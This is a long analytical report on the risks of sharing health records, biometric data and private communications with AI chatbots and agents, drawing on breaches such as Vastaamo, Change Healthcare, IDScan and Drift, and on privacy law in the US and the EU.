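The worst documented case of harm from leaked health data involved Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In November 2018 a hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, copied its records of about 33,000 patients. Many were children or people in treatment for severe trauma, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients* reports that the records included discussions of abuse and suicidal thoughts.

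The district court's judgment, Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), sets out what followed. In September 2020 Kivimäki demanded 40 bitcoin, then about €366,000, from the company. When it didn't pay, he published 100 patients' records on 21 October and another 100 the next day. On 23 October an error in his commands released all the rest at once. A day later he wrote to the patients and demanded €200 or €500 from each to keep their records off the internet, even though the records had already been released.

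The court convicted Kivimäki of 20,745 attempted extortions and 20 completed ones, which means he targeted at least 63% of the patients. He denied the crimes throughout. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that the conviction became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal.

#### What happened to the patients

The court found that publishing the records had caused great suffering. One patient, Tiina Parikka, told the BBC that the hacker's message brought back mental health problems that therapy had helped her overcome. BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* reports that at least one suicide has been linked to the case. The Independent quotes a lawyer for about 1,500 victims as saying that at least a few had killed themselves because of the leak. Parikka's account of her relapse is first-hand. The link to the deaths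 is harder to establish because some patients were already at risk, but that is not a reason to dismiss it.

The leak also harmed people whom patients had talked about. *Cybersecurity*, a 2023 paper on digital mental health, points out that people name their abusers in therapy and that records list relatives as emergency contacts. Some Vastaamo patients lost trust in mental health services, which prolongs the harm if it leads people to avoid therapy.

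Victims could recover little of this. Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000, about €18 per patient, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland* says the company's bankruptcy made it unlikely that anyone would collect the fine or that victims would get much. The State Treasury's *Victims of the Vastaamo data breach* says the state compensates victims for distress from the extortion, but not for distress from the hacking or the publication of true private facts, or for the cost of a credit ban. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrien kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reports that the Insurance Court raised 11 victims' awards by €500 in June and rejected 15 appeals. Piiroinen's *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (2026) reports that awards now range from €1,000 to €2,000, depending on how sensitive the notes were.

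These awards allow a rough comparison with card numbers. If an AI company had a 1% chance of leaking a card number in a year, the expected harm would be about 4 cents. Suppose therapy notes had the same chance of leaking, and that a leak like Vastaamo's did only €1,000 of harm to each patient, the bottom of the range. Treating a euro as a dollar, the expected harm would be:

*1% × chance that the leak ends like Vastaamo × $1,000*

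This exceeds 4 cents if more than one leak in 250 ends that way. The true loss is probably far more than €1,000, since the awards don't cover the publication itself. The notes would therefore be the greater risk even if far fewer leaks ended that way.

Attempts to extort individual patients may well be rare. The 20 Vastaamo patients who paid handed over €10,000 at most between them, a poor return on 33,000 stolen records. But in 2023, criminals who had attacked the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle also demanded $50 from individual patients.

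Refusing to use AI would not have protected any of these people, because a clinic held their records. The case is still relevant to AI because months of confiding in a chatbot can produce something close to therapy notes, stored under the user's account.

### A breach of more than half the country

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles insurance claims for much of the American health system. They took data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, although HIPAA Journal notes that the company couldn't remove every duplicate from the count. Depending on the person, the stolen data could include diagnoses, medicines, test results, insurance details and Social Security numbers, but the company said it had found no sign of full medical histories.

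The clearest harm came from the shutdown that followed, and it did not depend on anyone reading the stolen records. The US health department said the attack disrupted care and billing across the country (HHS, 2024). In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported an effect on patient care, such as delays in getting approval for treatment.

There is much less evidence that the exposure caused harm. NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack* reports that the company's monitoring had found no misuse of the data, and that a $22 million ransom had failed to get it deleted. The company had an interest in finding no misuse, and this kind of monitoring can easily miss a scam call that mentions a real prescription. No one can tell what the thieves will do with the data later.

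#### Medical identity theft

A thief with someone's insurance details can get treatment or drugs in that person's name. In a 2015 report by the Ponemon Institute, 65% of the American victims surveyed had paid to resolve the problem, an average of $13,500 each. That is many times the typical loss from card fraud, but the figure is old, and an industry group that campaigns against medical fraud sponsored the study. Many of the cases involved relatives using the victim's insurance, sometimes with permission.

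Details of the thief's treatment can also end up in the victim's medical record, where a wrong blood type or a missing allergy could be dangerous. The fear is plausible, though reliable counts of injuries are hard to find.

Medical identity thieves need a patient's insurance number, and a list of symptoms is almost useless to them. The risk of this theft is a good reason for covering the member number on a bill before showing it to a chatbot, but not for withholding symptoms such as a sore knee.

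### Health apps and advertisers

Some health companies have passed on their users' data deliberately. In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online therapy service, of promising privacy and then giving users' email addresses to Facebook and other advertising companies, and revealing that those users had sought therapy. Facebook matched more than four million of the addresses to its own accounts. BetterHelp used the information to find and advertise to similar people. It paid $7.8 million and admitted no wrongdoing. About 800,000 customers could claim a refund, so an equal split would have come to less than $10 each.

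The FTC made a similar accusation that year against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescriptions. It said GoodRx had sent Facebook lists of people who had bought particular medicines, to target them with health advertisements. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty, also without admitting wrongdoing. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had broken California's eavesdropping law by collecting what women told Flo, a period-tracking app.

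Only the jury trial produced a finding; the FTC's two cases ended in settlements. All three cases concern where the data went, and none established that anyone lost a job or an insurance policy as a result. For most users, the visible effect was an advertisement. An advertisement can still do damage if it appears on a shared screen, and people who object to companies trading their data need no further harm to justify refusing.

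The trade extends beyond advertising platforms to data brokers. Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, approached 37 brokers for a study published in 2023, and 11 were willing to sell data about Americans' mental health. She didn't trace the data to any harm, but the people it describes have no way of knowing who buys it.

Companies whose chatbots carry advertising have similar incentives. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, except in the EU and a few other places. It said it would not use conversations about health for this. BetterHelp had also promised to keep its users' health data private, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it broke that promise by sharing the data for advertising.

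#### Smartwatches and fitness trackers

In 2021 a security researcher found an unprotected database of about 61 million records, many of them from Fitbit devices and Apple's health software. It belonged to GetHealth, a company that combines data from different trackers. The records included names, birth dates and weights. The company quickly secured the database, and no misuse is known.

Smartwatch readings can reveal things the wearer doesn't know. Tejaswini Mishra and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2020 that smartwatch data could have flagged 63% of the COVID-19 cases they studied before symptoms began. The sample was small, and a hangover or a bad night's sleep can also raise the heart rate. But the wearer can't review a year of readings and remove the revealing ones, the way she can edit a message she has typed.

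After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many women feared that prosecutors would demand their period-tracking data, and many deleted their tracking apps. The best-known prosecutions have instead relied on private messages and web searches, so a question typed into a chatbot may carry more legal risk than a period-tracking app.

### Insurers and employers

People often fear that an insurer or employer will learn of an illness and use it against them. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the research, collects warnings that a data breach could make people lose their insurance or harm their education and work. The evidence for these predictions varies.

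Since 2014, federal law has barred American health insurers from rejecting people or charging them more because of an existing condition, so these insurers have less power to discriminate than many people assume. Life and disability insurers can still do both, but they usually ask applicants about their health and get permission to see their records, so they rarely need leaked data. Some also reward customers for sharing fitness data. John Hancock, an American life insurer, has offered this with all its policies since 2018. Such discounts can become a penalty for customers who refuse.

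Discrimination by employers is better documented. In a field experiment in the United States, Hipes and colleagues (2016) sent 635 fictitious job applications, some mentioning a past mental illness and others a past physical injury. Those mentioning a mental illness got significantly fewer replies. In Belgium, Baert and colleagues (2016) found that applicants who attributed a year out of work to depression got about 34% fewer interview invitations than those who had recently lost a job. Applicants who gave no reason for a year of unemployment fared about as badly, so employers may have been reacting partly to the gap.

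In both experiments the applicants revealed the illness themselves, so the results show that employers would use the information if they had it, but not how often it reaches them. Documented cases of employers acting on leaked health records, or on anything an AI company held, are hard to find, but that is weak reassurance because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

### Where American health privacy law stops

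The main federal law on health data privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only when certain organizations hold the data, though many Americans assume that the law protects their health data wherever it goes. For The Record's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Update* explains that HIPAA covers health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and contractors working for any of them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually none of these.

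| Who receives the data | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's own AI, or an AI company working for the hospital | Yes |
| A consumer chatbot, when the user describes symptoms | Usually not |
| A consumer chatbot, when the user connects or uploads a medical record | Usually not, though it still covers the hospital's copy |
| The maker of a smartwatch or period-tracking app | Usually not |

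The same blood test can therefore have two levels of protection at once. Advertising can hide the difference. According to the FTC, BetterHelp displayed a seal implying that it complied with HIPAA, although no government agency had checked.

HIPAA covered Change Healthcare but didn't prevent its data breach, and the law gives patients no right to sue. Therapy patients still have two protections that chatbot users lack. HIPAA protects a therapist's separately kept session notes more strictly than the rest of a patient's record, and federal courts generally can't force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in confidence.

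#### What fills the gap

The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers or treats them unfairly, as it did with BetterHelp. This works best when the company has broken a clear promise. The agency's Health Breach Notification Rule goes further by requiring health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone gets their data without their authorisation, and it counts the company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. The rule covers records that can draw health information from several sources. A chatbot connected to a hospital record and a smartwatch probably qualifies, but one that only receives typed messages may not.

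Some states offer more protection. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since March 2024, requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what the requested service needs, and a separate signed authorisation before it sells any. The law also covers health facts that a company infers from other data, and it lets people sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. California treats companies that offer mental health apps as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law. The legal protection for a woman who tells a chatbot about her depression therefore depends partly on where she lives.

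In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR protects health data held by consumer chatbot companies as well as hospitals. People can also claim compensation from a company that broke the rules, and the EU's top court held in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Vastaamo's patients had these rights too, but the company went bankrupt, so they could expect little compensation from it.

### Is mental health a special case?

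Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study wanted AI to do less for their mental health than for anything else the study covered, and there are good privacy reasons for caution. The most serious documented harm came from therapy notes, and Hipes and colleagues found that employers penalise a past mental illness more than a past injury. An account of someone's mental health also tends to include more about other people than an account of a broken wrist does.

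But exposure of physical health data can be just as damaging. In 2023 criminals who had hacked Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania published photographs of cancer patients undressed for treatment. The network agreed to a $65 million settlement, with around $70,000 due to each person in the photographs. Data about HIV, abortion or infertility can also expose people to shame or hostility. How much a disclosure could hurt depends on how detailed it is and who might see it. Whether the data concerns mental or physical health is only a rough guide to those two things.

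Some of the caution comes from fear of bad advice rather than concern about privacy. In Pew's June survey, 36% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for support with depression, while 17% thought the opposite and a third weren't sure. Someone who expects bad advice has a reason to stay away even if their data stays private. For anyone in danger of harming themselves, getting help from someone who can act matters more than any of the risks described here.

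Little evidence supports refusing to describe an ordinary symptom to an AI. A thief could do little with the description, and the answer may be useful. The same is true of general questions about anxiety or sleep. A detailed account of abuse or suicidal thoughts calls for more care, because a leak would be hard to recover from and no refund could make up for the harm.

People in the United States have good reason to refuse to connect a whole medical record to a chatbot, because HIPAA usually no longer protects the copy. They often lose little by refusing, since one test result can be enough to answer their question. People with a long and complicated illness lose more, because a chatbot that sees only one page may miss a drug interaction. Objections to sharing smartwatch readings are mostly about what companies might infer from them, and little harm has been recorded so far. A runner who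 wants help with her training can share last month's heart rates without connecting the watch.

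## Biometric data: faces, fingerprints and voices

The usual argument for keeping biometric data away from AI is that people can't replace a face after a leak the way they can replace a password. Fingerprints, too, stay much the same into old age. How well the argument works depends on what a person hands over, because a company can receive the same face in very different forms.

### A recording, a template or a yes

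If someone sends a chatbot a selfie or talks to it in voice mode, the company receives a picture or a recording. Anyone who obtains either can use it to imitate that person.

To recognise someone, a company makes a biometric template. For faces, software typically reduces a picture to a few hundred numbers, which are more alike for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. When the person comes back, the system makes new numbers from a new picture and accepts her if they are close enough to the old ones. This check against her own template is called verification, while identification searches for her among millions of templates and can be used to name a stranger on camera.

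An AI company may be able to use face recognition without receiving any biometric data. When someone approves a payment with their face on a recent iPhone, the phone compares the face with a template in a protected chip and sends the app only the result. An AI agent could use the same check to get the user's approval before every purchase.

People often confuse different kinds and uses of biometric data. In a 2018 survey by the University of Texas (2020), more than 42% of participants used biometrics to unlock their devices, but many of them did not seem to count this as giving biometric data to an organisation. The researchers thought these participants might not have recognised it as biometric data, or might see a phone as different from an organisation. Participants who held the second view were right about most phones. Even companies that buy face-checking systems don't always know the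 difference between verification and recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Cyberfraud victim advocates fear biometrics buyers rushing to deploy*. Someone who tells a pollster that she would never give an AI her face could mean a selfie, a facial template or the face unlock on her phone.

### What people say about their voices and faces

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant called ARC with 80 people aged 65 to 80. ARC asks about mood and memory, helps people plan exercise and social activities, and invites them to talk about their past. Over three days, participants had up to six conversations with it, lasting six minutes on average. They also rated how comfortable they would be if ARC used each of seven kinds of data to personalise its help, or passed it to a clinician or a care partner, such as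 a relative or home aide. The scale ran from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). The table shows four of the seven kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Used by ARC | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 | 5.89 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 | 5.24 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
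| Personal reminiscences | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

Participants were less comfortable sharing voice recordings than demographic details. Reminiscences scored lower still, though their difference from voice recordings was not statistically significant. Voice recordings scored only about a third of a point lower for comfort than chat history. A recorded conversation contains much the same words as a written one, so these participants didn't seem to mind sharing the sound of their voice much more than the words.

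All of these averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant was mildly comfortable. Opinions varied, especially about sending recordings to care partners (standard deviation 2.11). Participants also rated ARC higher than the human recipients. An older man may be less comfortable with his daughter hearing him describe his low moods than with software processing his voice. But participants rated ARC and the human recipients in separate scenarios on different days, so something other than the recipient may explain the difference.

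This study was unlikely to find many refusals, because all 80 participants had agreed to talk to a voice assistant and 71 had used ChatGPT before. The researchers had also told them that only the research team could see their data. Participants rated imagined uses of voice recordings, and they might have given lower ratings to a template that could identify their voice elsewhere.

#### Biometric checks in everyday life

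The Identity Theft Resource Center asked 1,177 US adults about identity checks that used selfies, live video, fingerprints, voices or eye scans. Biometric Update's *Expansion of biometric tech demands trust before adoption survey finds* reports that 87% had faced such a request in the past year and 63% had serious privacy concerns, but 91% went ahead and only about one in eleven backed out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Americans Want to Ban Biometric Use* reports that 39% thought the technology should be banned.

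Many people who complied may have had little choice, since refusing could mean losing access to an account or benefit. The survey also grouped all five kinds of biometric data together, so it can't show whether people who sent a selfie would have sent a fingerprint.

Polls by GetApp, a software-review company, asked about voice, fingerprint and face scans separately. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of consumers comfortable with voice scans fell from 34% to 20%, and with fingerprint scans from 63% to 50%, according to PaymentsJournal's *Consumer trust in biometric data security wanes*. The share comfortable with face scans fell from 44% to 33%, according to Biometric Update's *Survey sees US consumer confidence fall for biometrics*, which adds that GetApp disclosed little about its sample. Interviews for *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of ways to prove online that one is human, produced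 a similar ranking, with one participant saying that "fingerprint is fine, but face is too much".

This seems to contradict Prince and Wallsten's pricing study, in which a fingerprint was among the data people wanted the most money to share. But Prince and Wallsten asked about sharing the fingerprint with a company, while people who say they are comfortable with fingerprint scans may be thinking of their phone. If so, the results are compatible, because people are distinguishing between a template held by a company and one stored on their own phone, a distinction missing from the questions.

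A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, wanted systems that keep biometric data on the device and share only a secure token. Others object without knowing what happens to their data. In *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (2026), a former ride-hailing driver accepted a camera in a rented car but said he would be uncomfortable if the car captured biometric data, and he didn't know whether it did.

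### The permanence argument

The argument for refusing runs as follows:

1. A person can't change her face, fingerprints or voice.
2. If a company leaks them, criminals can therefore use them against her for the rest of her life.
3. A leaked password is dangerous only until she changes it.
4. So a leaked biometric does more harm than a leaked password, and she should keep hers from AI.

#### Replacing a template

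People can't replace their faces or fingerprints, but a company can sometimes replace the template made from them. In 2001 Nalini Ratha and colleagues at IBM proposed "cancelable biometrics", in which a system distorts the image or its features in a repeatable way before making the template. If the template leaks, the company picks a new distortion, and the stolen version no longer matches. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 calls for templates that can be renewed in this way, can't be used to rebuild the original, and can't be linked to the same person's templates at other companies.

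Without such protection, a template can be used to reconstruct a person's face. In 2018 Guangcan Mai and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from the numbers in ordinary templates. They tested the rebuilt faces on a face-recognition system set to let through one impostor in a thousand. The system accepted 95% of them when it compared them with the original photograph, and 58% when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. A company's claim that it keeps "only numbers" is therefore little reassurance unless it also protects them.

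Users can rarely tell whether a company protects its biometric templates. Template protection also doesn't cover selfies or voice recordings, which are what most people give a chatbot.

#### Using a stolen face or fingerprint

A password works because it is secret, and a face isn't secret, so the second premise is wrong to treat a biometric as a kind of password. Designers of a good system assume that strangers can get a picture of the user, so they make the system check that a living person is present. It may prompt her to turn her head, or measure depth so that a flat photograph fails. If the system is on her phone, a thief with her template would also need the phone.

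These liveness checks can fail. In 2020 researchers at the security group Cisco Talos made fake fingerprints with a 3D printer and fooled the sensors they tested about 80% of the time, though the work took months and some devices resisted every attempt. Criminals can also skip the camera and feed a false video straight into the app. Shanghai prosecutors said in 2021 that two people had bought photographs online, animated them to get past a government face check, and then issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

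In India, a fingerprint and an identity number can be enough to withdraw cash through a local agent. Gangs took fingerprints from property deeds on government websites, copied them onto silicone and withdrew other people's money. In Thailand, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Group-IB, criminals used phone malware to trick people into recording videos of their faces, apparently to pass the checks in banking apps.

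In all these cases the criminals used pictures, videos or prints. Documented fraud with stolen templates is much harder to find. In 2015 the US government's personnel office said hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. In 2019 researchers found an unsecured database belonging to Suprema, a security company, with the fingerprints of more than a million people. Neither leak has led to a publicly known wave of break-ins. A foreign intelligence service could still use the fingerprints stolen in 2015 to expose an undercover officer, and the public would probably never hear of it.

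#### Comparing a leaked password

Passwords are easier to change than faces but also far easier to misuse. Criminals use software to try leaked passwords on thousands of other sites, which works because people reuse them. They don't need a silicone copy or a fake video, as they might to imitate a fingerprint or face, and the owner may not learn of the leak for months.

A leaked biometric has a lower chance of misuse in any one year than a leaked password, but it stays exposed for more years. Suppose, for illustration, that a leaked password has a 5% chance of misuse before its owner changes it. A leaked face template would carry the same total risk over 50 years if its chance of misuse were about 0.1% a year. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so permanence alone doesn't settle which leak is worse. A bank can also stop accepting voices as proof of identity, and a stolen voice will then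 no longer give access to its accounts.

The permanence of biometric data is a stronger argument for protecting anonymity than for fearing theft. Someone who has a woman's face template and her name can pick her out of a crowd or an old photograph for many years, without having to fool a liveness check. She can't prevent this by changing her bank's settings.

Refusing to give an AI a photograph of yourself protects your anonymity only if nobody else has one with your name attached. Clearview AI, an American company, has built a face-search service for police from billions of pictures on the public web. Anyone with a named photograph on an employer's website may already be in its database.

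### Imitation without a breach

Voices can also be copied without the speaker's consent. In March 2024 OpenAI said that its Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, which a short video on social media can provide. A year later Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four let testers clone a voice from public audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed.

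People are poor at spotting cloned voices. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the person it imitated about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. Cloned voices have also fooled some automated checks. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by phone using his date of birth and a clone of his voice.

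The best-known theft by imitation involved no leak of biometric data. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of colleagues, including the chief financial officer. Police believed the criminals had made the deepfakes from public footage. The Biometrics Institute (2025), an industry body, surveyed people who work in the field, and 85% of respondents agreed that deepfakes were a major concern for biometric recognition.

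Refusing to speak to a chatbot would give most people with videos online little protection against voice-cloning scams, though it would do more for someone with no public recordings. An AI company's recordings could also be more useful to a scammer than a holiday video, because they may contain hours of clear speech, stored with the user's name and conversations about her family. A caller who imitates her voice will be more convincing if he also knows about her mother's operation.

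The victims of such a call would be her relatives or colleagues, and her own caution can't fully protect them. They can call back on a number they know, or agree on a code word with her, which works whether or not her voice has leaked.

### Licences and selfies

The largest recent leaks have involved photo identity documents. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs on Security, 1 September 2026) revealed a criminal service, Nexus, that offered more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. It also listed more than 10 million identity cards, more than 3 million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. Many records included photographs. The reporter, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there, in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet versions.

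Krebs searched for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine. All nine had travelled on or close to the dates on their scans, and several had rented cars. With help from others, he traced the images to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for businesses. Its customers include cannabis shops, gun stores and banks, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026). IDScan posted a notice about the breach on 4 September but told search engines not to list the page.

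It is unclear how many people the breach affected. IDScan told the Illinois attorney general that the hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 and that the breach affected an estimated 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A later filing gave 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). If the sellers' count was also right, each person would have about 11 licence scans on average (153 million scans divided by 14 million people). A regular at a cannabis shop might have that many, but it seems high for an average. IDScan didn't explain its estimate, and the sellers had a reason to exaggerate, though a blank search of their site returned roughly as many results as they claimed.

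A leaked licence links a face to a name, a birth date and usually a home address. A thief can use these details to apply for credit, as with a Social Security number, and a stalker can use them to find someone's home. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher whose own licence was for sale, told Whittaker that the breach was especially damaging because it threatened people's anonymity.

#### Proving one's age

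None of these people had given their licence to an AI, but AI companies have begun to ask for similar data. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated the age of ChatGPT users. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Other online services ask for a government document.

Such collections have leaked more than once. In July 2025, hackers took about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. People posted the pictures on a message board, and someone built a website for rating the women's looks. That October, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor had exposed identity documents from users who had appealed a decision about their age (Techdirt, *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach*, 2025). Discord put the number at about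 70,000. In August 2026, a researcher found an open database with more than 9 million user images at ClarityCheck, which offers identity checks and searches by photograph (TechRadar, *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*).

The pictures in the Tea leak harmed people by showing who used the app, without anyone breaking into an account or copying a biometric template.

A website can check someone's age without seeing her documents. The EU has introduced an app that gives websites cryptographic proof only that the user is old enough. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that users must still prove their identity to set up the app, which gives hackers a target at that stage. That is true, but one check by an authority that already has the user's details adds less risk than a new copy at every website that asks. Wu and colleagues'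 participants often withheld passport details even from an assistant that needed them, and such a proof would let them keep those details private.

### What the law counts as biometric

European and Illinois law both depend on which form the data take.

| What the company receives | GDPR Article 9 | Illinois biometric law |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph or voice recording | Not biometric data by itself | The law excludes photographs and lists voiceprints, not recordings |
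| A template made to recognise someone | Covered | Covered |
| A yes or no from the user's phone | No biometric data to cover | Not covered, on a 2022 appeal ruling about Apple |

Under the GDPR, biometric data come from technical processing that makes it possible to identify someone uniquely or confirm their identity. They get the stricter protection of Article 9 only when they are processed to identify someone uniquely. A recording of a woman asking a chatbot for a recipe is ordinary personal data. If the company makes a voiceprint from it to recognise her next time, it needs her explicit consent or another exception. It would need the same to infer an illness from her voice, because that would be health data.

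The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax this for verification, but only when the user alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking them. The Commission thus treats a template stored on a phone as safer than one on a company's server, which fits the evidence.

#### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. Unlike most American privacy laws, it lets people sue. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

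In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the notice or release that Illinois law requires. His mother sued without claiming that anyone had misused the print. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that she didn't need to show any further injury, because the boy had lost the control over his biometric data that the law was meant to give him. People can therefore get compensation even if, like nearly everyone, they can't show that anyone misused their data.

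In 2023 the same court ruled in a case against White Castle, a restaurant chain, that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion for the fingerprint scans they used to see their payslips. In August 2024 the state changed the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way. That removed the most extreme awards, but people can still sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In Texas only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law, and Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case there over face recognition in photographs.

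#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses even if the user has agreed to them. Since February 2025 companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. They also may not use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The Act bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, and restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

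The ban on employers using software to judge workers' moods from their voices doesn't stop a consumer chatbot from doing the same to its users. A person who refuses voice mode because she doesn't want a company to analyse her mood is therefore protecting herself from something that ban doesn't cover. The ban on collecting faces from the internet doesn't mention voices.

### Which biometric refusals hold up

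Refusing to let a company keep a face template or voiceprint is usually sensible, because the user gains little from agreeing. A phone can confirm its owner's identity without sending biometric data anywhere. Another reason to decline voice recognition at a bank is that cloned voices have passed such checks.

People have little reason to refuse the phone's own face or fingerprint check, at least as protection against a leak at an AI company. The check makes an agent safer, since the agent can't spend money without the owner's approval. It has a drawback in the United States, where police may try to make a suspect unlock a phone with a finger. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* believed that courts allow this but don't allow police to demand a password. Federal appeals courts disagree about fingers, however. One allowed police to compel the unlock in 2024, and another ruled against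 it in 2025. Someone who expects to meet the police at a protest can switch off face or fingerprint unlock and use a passcode.

Whether people have good reason to keep selfies and voice recordings from AI depends on what is already public. A teacher with videos on her school's website adds little risk by asking a chatbot aloud how to cook rice. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has much more to lose from a new picture or recording with her name attached, so she has good reason to type instead of speaking and to avoid sharing photos of her face.

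The evidence most strongly supports refusing to upload an identity document together with a selfie. Collections of these have leaked repeatedly, and they link a face to a name and often an address. People who refuse may lose access to the service, unless they can prove their age another way, such as with an app that reveals nothing else.

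## Private communications and other people's secrets

A mailbox contains messages from hundreds of other people, often written in confidence, whereas a selfie mostly exposes the person who took it. Mailbox owners are unlikely to ask those people before giving an AI agent access. The term "private communications" also covers several things with different risks: the content of messages, records of who wrote to whom, conversations with the AI itself, and permission to send messages in the user's name.

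### Contacts and metadata

Contact lists and metadata can reveal secrets even without the messages themselves. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford published a study of 823 volunteers' phone metadata, with no record of what the callers said. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this person had a heart-rhythm disorder and confirmed it from public information. They chose the example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such inferences succeed.

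When Google launched the social network Buzz in 2010, it made public the names of the people some users emailed most. According to the FTC, users complained that these included ex-spouses, patients and competitors. An AI agent rarely needs a whole address book, since it can send an email with one address.

### A mailbox can open other accounts

When someone forgets a password, most websites email them a link to set a new one, so anyone who can read their incoming email can get into many of their other accounts. In 2012, hackers tricked Apple's support staff into giving them access to the Apple account of Mat Honan, a technology journalist. They used his Apple email address to reset his Gmail password, then used Gmail to take over his Twitter account. They also erased the data on his phone, tablet and laptop, including photographs of his daughter.

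Read-only access, which reassured most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' study, protects a mailbox less than it seems to, because a thief who can read a password-reset email can use the link in it. Accounts that also require a code from an app or a physical key are much safer.

Hijackers use a stolen mailbox against its owner's contacts too. In a 2014 study of Gmail accounts, Google researchers found that victims' contacts were 36 times more likely than other users to be hijacked later. Hijackers spent about three minutes judging whether an account was worth exploiting, partly by searching it for financial terms. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from "business email compromise", in which criminals take over or imitate an email account to redirect payments. That total covers mainly businesses, and many of the criminals only faked an address without breaking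 into an account.

An AI company with standing access to a user's account holds a digital key that works without the user's password, and a thief can steal that key. In August 2025 hackers stole such keys from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams. They used the keys to copy customer records from hundreds of companies and to read email in a small number of Google accounts. The attack didn't depend on any of the affected companies mishandling its own passwords. Google and Salesforce, which hosted the records, cancelled the keys.

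### Delegating the email but not the mailbox

Wheeler and colleagues found that communication and travel were among the tasks people were most willing to delegate. But the ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues studied firmly rejected giving a chatbot access to their email, which an agent would need for many communication tasks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A tenant who wants help answering her landlord can paste his email into an AI and send the reply herself, delegating most of the work while disclosing one message. Wheeler and colleagues' participants often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final decision.

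The tension is real for tasks that require access to the mailbox, such as sorting new mail or finding a lost booking. Some people who like the idea of handing over these tasks may change their minds when they see the permission screen. The two studies also surveyed different people. A better test would offer the same people the same task with access to one message, one conversation or the whole mailbox.

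### What people will let an agent reveal

Guo and colleagues studied the sending of messages in an experiment that showed people nine versions of each one. They took 60 scenarios from an existing collection in which someone shares information in a way that breaks a social norm. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a woman who has survived violence from her partner.

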